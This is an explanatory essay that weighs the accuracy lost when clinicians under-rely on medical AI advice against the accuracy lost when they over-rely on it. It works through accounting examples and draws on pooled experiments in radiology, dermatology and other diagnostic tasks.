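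The prescription was the same each time, so the clinicians were penalizing the use of AI rather than a worse decision. They did so even though they rated AI as somewhat useful for making accurate assessments, with an average of 4.30 out of 7.

A physician who wants to look skilled therefore has a reason to avoid AI, or to present it as a check on a decision already made. That could lead to neglect, because people who have committed to a diagnosis may be slow to revise it. But the penalty applies to visible use, and a physician who consults a chatbot privately can adopt its whole answer without losing standing. Reputation may therefore affect whether physicians admit to using AI more than it affects how much weight they give its advice.

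The penalty may not be specific to AI either. Yang and colleagues cite research showing that people who seek advice can look less competent, but their study had no comparison with a physician who consulted a textbook or a colleague. It also covered only one health system and one treatment decision, and it measured clinicians' opinions of a hypothetical colleague rather than their own behavior.

Fear of lawsuits and concern for reputation are not good explanations for neglect in the chest X-ray experiment. Both pressures were mostly absent, since no patient could sue over an answer and using the AI was part of the assigned task. Habits formed at work could still have influenced the radiologists.

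### What the expert knows and the AI doesn't

An expert who has information that the program lacks can reject its advice without underweighting it. Suppose a physician puts the chance of a disease at 2% based on a patient's symptoms and history, and an AI's flag multiplies the odds by ten. A physician who gives the flag full weight would raise the chance to only 17%, and may reasonably decide that the disease is absent. Someone who saw only the flag and the rejection might suspect neglect.

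An expert may also know why the AI raised a flag. In a study by Lebovitz and colleagues, a lung radiologist recognized that two areas the program had marked were bits of bone, which can resemble a nodule. Such marks should barely change the radiologist's estimate of the chance of cancer, just as a shadow already explained as an old scar should not change it much.

Private knowledge can justify disagreeing with an AI, but not doing worse than a formula that combines the AI's prediction with the expert's own answer, because the expert has all the information the formula uses and possibly more. In the fact-checking experiment, such a formula was right 75.3% of the time, while the participants whose answers it used were right 73.3% of the time. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky conclude that at least 7.7% of the participants' mistakes came from combining the information badly. The share is larger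 if the participants had knowledge that their answers didn't capture.

The same reasoning applies to the chest X-ray experiment, where the radiologists' unaided answers already reflected what they saw in the image and any clinical history they had. The researchers accounted for those answers when they estimated the weights, and still found that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight.

A single probability can't convey everything a radiologist knows, such as whether they have spotted the feature that misled the AI. That knowledge could justify ignoring some predictions. But the radiologists' average accuracy did not rise in the experiment, although it would have if they had ignored only the predictions they had good reason to doubt and used the rest.

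Hospital records rarely include the expert's probability before and after seeing the AI's result, so private knowledge is harder to rule out there.

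## Whether underreliance or overreliance costs more

Whatever makes experts discount an AI, the cost depends on how many correct diagnoses they lose by it. Overreliance loses correct diagnoses too, and the size of each loss depends on how often the mistake is possible as well as how often the expert makes it:

> loss from underreliance = share of cases where only the AI is right × how often the expert rejects the AI in those cases
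>
> loss from overreliance = share of cases where only the expert is right × how often the expert accepts the AI's answer in those cases

Suppose a radiologist and an AI separately check the same scans for one disease. Both are right on 72% of scans, only the AI is right on 18%, only the radiologist is right on 3%, and neither is right on 7%. The radiologist is therefore right 75% of the time and the AI 90%. They disagree on 21% of scans. The table shows what happens if the radiologist sides with the AI in some of those disagreements, chosen at random.

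| Disagreements in which the radiologist follows the AI | Loss from underreliance | Loss from overreliance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 points | 0 | 75% |
| Half | 9 points | 1.5 points | 82.5% |
| Nine in ten | 1.8 points | 2.7 points | 88.5% |
| All | 0 | 3 points | 90% |

A radiologist who always knew whether to trust the AI or their own reading would score 93%. The gap between a radiologist's actual score and 93% is the accuracy lost to underreliance plus the accuracy lost to overreliance. If the radiologist follows the AI in half of their disagreements, underreliance loses six times as much accuracy as overreliance. If they follow it in nine out of ten, overreliance loses more, but they would still score higher by following the AI more often. We therefore can't reliably tell from the larger loss whether an expert should follow the AI more or less.

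The AI's lead in accuracy always equals the share of cases where only the AI is right minus the share where only the expert is right, here 18 minus 3, or 15 points. So if the AI is more accurate, underreliance is possible in more cases than overreliance is. The ratio between the two shares also depends on whether the expert and the AI fail on the same cases. If this radiologist and this AI made their errors independently, only the AI would be right on 22.5% of scans and only the radiologist on 7.5%, a ratio of three to one instead of six to one. When their errors overlap more, the radiologist can catch fewer of the AI's mistakes.

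### When the balance shifts

Suppose instead that the AI and the radiologist are equally accurate, and each is the only one right on 10.5% of scans. Both then score 82.5%. A radiologist who follows the AI in a third of disagreements, again at random, loses 7 points to underreliance and 3.5 to overreliance. Following it in two thirds reverses the losses, but accuracy stays at 82.5%. Here, accuracy would improve only if the radiologist got better at telling good advice from bad, not if they changed how often they followed the AI.

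Counting correct answers also treats a missed disease and a false alarm as equally bad. In the original example of 1,000 patients, the AI alone is right on 180 and the radiologist alone is right on 30. Suppose the AI is mainly better at clearing healthy people, so that 170 of the 180 are healthy patients the radiologist would call sick and the other 10 are sick patients the radiologist would miss. Suppose also that 20 of the 30 are sick patients the AI would miss and the other 10 are healthy patients it would call sick.

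If the radiologist follows the AI half the time, underreliance causes 85 false alarms and 5 missed diseases, while overreliance causes 5 false alarms and 10 missed diseases. Overreliance is worse if missing a disease is more than 16 times as bad as a false alarm. But if the AI's main strength is finding disease that the radiologist overlooks, the more missed disease matters, the worse underreliance is.

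The calculation also assumes that the radiologist forms an opinion before seeing the AI's. Suppose the AI's answer appears first, and in half of the cases where they would have disagreed, the radiologist reads the scan the same way as the AI. A researcher who recorded the radiologist's first impression would find that only the AI was right on 9% of scans and only the radiologist on 1.5%. If the radiologist follows the AI in half of these remaining disagreements, the recorded losses are 4.5 points from underreliance and 0.75 from overreliance. Overreliance loses another 1.5 points that go unrecorded, because the radiologist would have been right but never formed the judgment. With those included, underreliance causes twice as much loss as overreliance, not six times as much.

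A radiologist who copies every AI answer without forming a judgment scores 90%, the best result in the table. But the AI could get worse, perhaps because the hospital buys a new scanner. If its accuracy falls to 60%, so does this radiologist's, while one who still reads the scans independently can ignore the AI and score 75%.

### Both errors in the same people

Researchers who use Schemmer and colleagues' framework summarize reliance with two rates. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when only the AI is right, and relative self-reliance is how often they keep their own answer when only they are right. Ideally both would be 100%. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), some researchers combine measures of the two kinds of reliance into a sum or a ratio. Adding the two rates weights them equally, even if one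 kind of disagreement is six times as common as the other.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured rates of underreliance and overreliance in 46 physicians who treat skin diseases. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first unaided and then after seeing an answer from CORA, a language model that searches medical texts and cites its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

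The physicians lost 61 correct answers to underreliance on CORA and 17 to overreliance. They adopted CORA's answer in 110 of the 171 decisions where only CORA was right, and kept their own in 31 of the 48 where only they were right. Both rates are about 64%, so underreliance lost more answers because CORA alone was right more often than the physicians alone were. The physicians also abandoned six correct answers that CORA agreed with. The published counts imply that CORA was right 87.5% of the time, so always copying it would have beaten the physicians' assisted score by about 5 points.

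The table applies the same accounting to these physicians and to a larger collection of experiments in *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026).

| | Only the AI right | AI rejected | Loss from underreliance | Only the person right | AI accepted | Loss from overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues | 23% | 36% | 8.3 points | 6.5% | 35% | 2.3 points |
| Berger and colleagues | 21% | 66% | about 14 points | 13% | 20% | about 2.6 points |

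Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets containing more than 41,000 judgments. In four of them, physicians diagnosed skin cancer or growths in the colon, and in the rest, people judged things such as online reviews and faked videos. The AI was right 77% of the time. People mostly stuck to their first answer, which helped them avoid bad advice but led them to reject far more good advice. If they had followed the AI in every disagreement, they would have lost about 13 points to overreliance, instead of the 16.5 they lost to underreliance and overreliance combined.

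These losses are approximate because they are products of averages from very different tasks. In four of the ten data sets, different people answered with and without AI, so Berger and colleagues had to estimate acceptance by comparing the groups. Chanda and colleagues observed each physician's change of mind directly, but their figures for overreliance are based on only 48 decisions. Their physicians may also have corrected some errors just by reconsidering the question.

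Even so, underreliance reduced accuracy more than overreliance did in both analyses. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians who were wrong at first corrected themselves with AI in only 35% to 47% of cases, and every senior physician changed more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong. The imbalance was more extreme in *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, where the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right and most physicians were wrong on 13 of 40 rare cases, and the reverse never happened. After physicians saw the model's answers, the number of such cases fell from 13 to 4. Judged by majorities, physicians could lose accuracy only by ignoring the model, but some overreliance was possible because individual physicians could still have been right in cases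 that the majority got wrong.

Persuasive evidence can change this balance. When the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study thought that at least one citation supported CORA's answer, they lost 28 correct answers to underreliance and 15 to overreliance. When they thought none did, they lost 33 to underreliance and 2 to overreliance. CORA was right more often when it had a supporting citation. But when CORA was wrong, physicians who had started with the correct answer usually gave it up if they believed the citation. The researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference.

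*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows a similar tradeoff between two interfaces for an AI that was right on 75% of trials. With the first interface, people followed correct advice 77.4% of the time, compared with 67.8% with the second, but they overrode wrong advice only 35.4% of the time, compared with 43.8%. Across all trials, following more correct advice raised accuracy by 7.2 percentage points, while following more wrong advice lowered it by at most 2.1. The first interface improved accuracy by making people follow a usually correct AI more often, not by making them better at recognizing its errors.

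Berger and colleagues tested a different way of settling disagreements. A person and the AI answer separately, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of cases when it was right, about twice as often as people who had to abandon their own answer. They also sided with it in 53% of cases when it was wrong, compared with 20% for people who had to abandon their own answer. By the accounting above, this more than doubles the loss from wrong advice, to about 7 points, but cuts the loss from rejected good advice from 14 points to 6. In their simulations, overall accuracy was 4.45 points higher than when people received the AI's advice. The method required a second opinion in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the task.

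In one of the nonmedical tasks, 271 laypeople predicted whether people convicted of crimes in Pennsylvania would be arrested again. The program was right only 67% of the time. Participants showed the same reluctance to switch, and the tiebreaking method was 5.8 points more accurate than giving people the program's advice. The same analysis would be harder to do for judges, because nobody can observe whether someone who stays in jail would have been arrested if released.

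### What pooled experiments show

Few studies measure both underreliance and overreliance, but many compare the performance of people, AI and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by how much scores typically vary. A g of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

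People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were more accurate than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (g = −0.54).

A fixed habit of mostly trusting oneself could explain part of this reversal, since it does little harm when the person is usually right and a lot when the AI is. But it can't explain how people with AI sometimes do better than either alone. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, while people with AI reached 90%. Choosing at random between the person's answer and the AI's would have given a result between 73% and 81%, so these people must have recognized when the AI was right. When the task was to spot fake hotel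 reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with AI 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging advice about it.

For yes-or-no decisions, a team that does worse than its AI must have rejected correct advice more often than incorrect advice. Underreliance therefore lowered the team's accuracy, but overreliance may have lowered it too, because the team may also have accepted errors it could have caught. Chance alone can also produce a shortfall, because the team is compared with the better of two measured scores, and luck tends to inflate the higher one.

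The results also varied greatly between experiments, most of which weren't medical. The shortfall came mainly from tasks where people chose among fixed options, as in most diagnosis. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

The pattern has persisted with generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and pool 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people or AI working alone (g = −0.35). Without outlying experiments, the shortfall shrinks to −0.20. The studies cover many uses besides diagnosis, and the researchers themselves checked only small samples of the agents' work.

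Reviews limited to clinicians have similar but less precise results. Peng Liu and colleagues pooled 52 clinical studies in 2025 and found that AI can improve clinicians' performance (abstract in HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, 2025), but Medical Economics reports that the clinician-AI teams did no better than medical AI alone. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other.

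In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found only ten eligible studies. They could pool diagnostic accuracy from just two, and the result was compatible with anything from a large harm to a huge benefit. In two others, scores for diagnosis and treatment improved by an average of 4.9 points, but the predicted effect in a new setting ranged from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41.

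There is more evidence from cancer imaging. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* pooled 23 studies. With AI, clinicians detected 79% of cancers, compared with 66% without it, and correctly cleared 87% of patients who did not have cancer, compared with 82%. The reviewers did not consider the overall improvement statistically significant.

### X-rays, mammograms and vignettes

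The balance between underreliance and overreliance differs between the medical settings with the most evidence. In the chest X-ray experiment, the AI and the radiologists were each right about 92% of the time when researchers converted their probabilities to yes-or-no answers and counted all the findings. The AI must therefore have been right when the radiologist was wrong about as often as the reverse, so neither error had many more opportunities to occur than the other, unlike in the worked example.

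Agarwal and colleagues' estimates imply that correct updating would have reduced the average error in radiologists' probabilities by 7.7 points. If their only mistake had been automation neglect, or giving the AI too little weight, the reduction would have been about 5.4 points, so neglect alone would have removed about 2.3 points of the possible gain. Adding signal dependence neglect, or counting shared evidence twice, eliminates the remaining 5.4. On these numbers, double counting reduced accuracy more than underweighting the AI did, though the exact split is doubtful because the model with both mistakes underestimates how much AI helped in the most favorable cases.

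In mammography screening, whether underreliance or overreliance does more harm depends on how many needless recalls are acceptable to find one cancer. Recalling every patient whose AI flag the London readers dismissed would have been worthwhile only if finding one cancer justified about 25 needless recalls, or more if the recalls would have missed some of the tumors.

German radiologists who overruled the AI's all-clear made about 94 needless recalls for each cancer they found. If finding one cancer justifies fewer than 94 needless recalls, these radiologists should have accepted more all-clears. If it justifies more than 25, the London readers should have accepted more flags. Between 25 and 94, both groups relied on the AI too little, and no number makes both groups' decisions right on average. The groups used different programs in different countries, and many of the German radiologists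 hadn't seen the all-clear, so this doesn't prove that any one hospital was inconsistent.

Written cases give the clearest examples of underreliance reducing accuracy, at least when the model is much better than the physician. In McDuff and colleagues' study, the physicians' final lists left out at least about 20 correct diagnoses that were on the AI's lists, though the physicians' follow-up questions may have caused some of these omissions. Overreliance led physicians to drop the correct diagnosis in at most 11 cases, and perhaps in almost none, since they dropped about as many after an ordinary search.

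Overreliance can be the bigger problem when the model is not much more accurate than physicians. In the ALLIANCE trial, the certified software was no more accurate than the physicians who used it, and they often followed its mistakes. Physicians who learned to defer to a much better model could carry the habit over to a worse one.

### The numbers still missing

To compare the losses from underreliance and overreliance in a hospital, researchers need to know what the clinician would have decided alone, what the AI advised, what the clinician did next, and which diagnosis was correct. Few studies have all four. Goh and colleagues' vignette trial has no record of what physicians with ChatGPT thought before using it. The records of lung scans lack an independent diagnosis, and the Swedish screening trial had no group in which the AI decided alone.

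Only 54 of the 451 experiments in *AutoAnalysis* provided the AI's own score. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers defined effectiveness inconsistently and usually measured short-term task performance instead of patient outcomes.

Experiments with planted errors can't fill these gaps, because clinicians may respond differently to an AI that is rarely wrong. Multiplying the rate at which clinicians accept planted errors by the AI's real error rate would also overstate the loss if clinicians would have made many of the same errors without the AI. Hospitals that show the AI's answer first have no record of which errors those are.
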